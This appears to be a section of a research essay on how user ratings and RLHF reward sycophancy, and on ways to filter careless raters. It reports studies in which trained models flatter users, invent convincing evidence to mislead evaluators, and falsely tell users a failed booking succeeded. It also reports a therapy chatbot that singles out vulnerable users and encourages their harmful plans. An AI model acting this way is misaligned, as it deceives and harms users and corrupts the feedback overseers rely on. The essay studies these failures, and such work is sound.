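Users choose whether to rate an answer, so the ratings can be biased. Suppose 40% of users like a flattering answer and 60% dislike it. If 5% of those who like it give a thumbs-up, but only 1% of those who dislike it give a thumbs-down because most just close the window, then 2% of all users rate it positively and 0.6% negatively. That makes 77% of the ratings positive for an answer that most users disliked. The bias could run the other way if annoyed users rate more often, and OpenAI does not say in its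 posts who rates answers or how often.

Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because recruited participants also penalise candour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), nearly 400 people from Prolific discussed policy or got feedback on their emails from one of four randomly assigned versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their instructions. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

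Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any other, but they did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This suggests that people may mark down disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. The accurate version's style may also have lowered its ratings, since its instructions affected style as well as accuracy.

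In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to say that the AI they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user felt understood or got useful advice, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups can't separate the two.

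Some users want validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found ChatGPT users who considered its feedback worthless once they noticed it would support any position, but also users who credited its validation with improving their mental health. The second group's ratings are accurate if they are meant to record what users enjoyed, but not if the developer treats them as evidence that an answer was right or good for the user.

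Users also rate an answer before they know its consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. It used an AI classifier to find three kinds of conversation: those that risked giving the user false beliefs, those in which the user handed over moral judgements to the model, and those in which the user handed over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

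The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having already acted on words or judgements that were not really their own, and these users often expressed regret. It stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Asking for ratings later, as OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction might involve, would therefore help with mistakes that users come to notice but not with false beliefs that they keep.

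These comparisons show an association, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The ratings also covered whole conversations. A bias in ratings does not automatically carry over to the reward model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to 360 invented prompts. The share of answers that risked these harms changed little, so the reward model neither corrected the problem nor reproduced the users' apparent preference.

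### When judges cannot check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on judges who lack the time or information to check an answer, before the GPT-4o update. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained policies on two tasks and measured how well people could judge the outputs before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

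The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena users' votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
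|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the outputs were hardly more accurate. In the first reading test, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

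Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that study's training code. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy, so in about 86–88% of cases the policy could not have worked out the answer. The reward models did not see the passage. A policy trained this way can learn to sound right but cannot learn to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

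They reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer policy model that could read the whole passage, and a reward model that could read it too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages again, accuracy barely improved, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings.

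*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, was published with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that cutting long texts is common in training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF. The models did mislead the evaluators, but their training had made honesty nearly useless. Hiding most of the passage from the reward model is a fair way to imitate hurried judges, but that does not justify hiding it from the policy too. A chatbot, however, often has information that its users lack. Neither team tested that case, in which the policy could read the whole passage but the reward model could not.

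Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did test something like it, with simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one scenario, a chatbot tried and failed to book a ticket, and the user could see only what the chatbot told them. Simulated users tended to rate an honest report of the error badly. After repeated rounds of training on thumbs ratings, the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. Carroll also worked on the critique, which accepts that training on user feedback can produce misleading models.

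In another scenario, users asked a therapy chatbot to support harmful plans such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test could easily miss this because it averages over all users. The simulation made the vulnerable users easy to identify, and an 8-billion-parameter model simulated most of the users, so the result shows that such ratings can teach a policy this behaviour, but not how often real ratings do.

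### The case for user feedback

User ratings are cheap and plentiful, and they cover whatever people ask about, including subjects that no hired annotator knows. The person who asked is often the best judge of the answer. OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' approval helped get the April update released, but user feedback after the launch was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it.

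The obvious weakness is that nobody checks whether users are paying attention. Since gold questions are hard to set for them, Cai and Li propose in *Users as Annotators* to pair answers from a stronger model, A, and a weaker one, B, and to judge each user by how often they choose A:

P(user picks A) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here μ is the share of comparisons that A would win if every user were careful. As in the analysis of repeated items, a user's attentiveness, η, is the share of pairs they judge carefully rather than at random.

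A developer cannot estimate both μ and η from the choices alone. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or attentive only a fifth of the time with μ at 100%. Cai and Li therefore suggest that engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. An algorithm then starts from a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, estimates each user's η, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. The developer keeps only the labels of users who seem attentive.

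Cai and Li tested the method by training policies with DPO on labels from 400 simulated users, who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and coin tosses made the rest. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the policy's win rate against the untrained model by between one and six points in four tests, despite the smaller dataset. The gain depended on the difference between the two models:

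| μ | Win rate, all users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, careful and careless users cannot be told apart, so filtering does not help. The experiment covers every step from labels to policy, but random carelessness was its simulated users' only fault.

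### Would the filter have caught the flattery?

OpenAI could not have applied the filter directly to thumbs ratings, because the filter requires a choice between two answers. If OpenAI had used it on side-by-side comparisons, the result would have depended on which model OpenAI believed was better.

Suppose 100 users all read carefully. Of these, 70 like flattery and pick a flattering model over a candid one in 70% of comparisons, while the other 30 prefer candour and pick the flattering model in only 30%. The flattering model wins 58% of the comparisons overall, so the A/B results might lead the developer to treat it as the stronger model. In that case, the 30 users who prefer candour pick the "stronger" model less than half the time. The formula doesn't allow for an attentive person who does this, so it gives these 30 users an η near 0 and the filter removes them. The flattering model's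 share of wins then rises from 58% to 70%.

If the developer assumes the candid model is stronger, the filter removes the other 70 users instead, and the candid model wins 70% of the remaining comparisons. That would reduce the flattery, but only by wrongly treating most users as careless. The result would mainly reflect the judgment of the experts who decided which model was better.

A more direct method would be to have careful judges label a few hundred pairs in which agreeing with the user conflicts with being accurate. The developer could then measure how much more users' choices favor agreement than the judges' do and subtract the difference, as Xia and colleagues did with AI labels. But the developer has to suspect flattery before choosing those pairs, and OpenAI's release process in April 2025 included no test for it.
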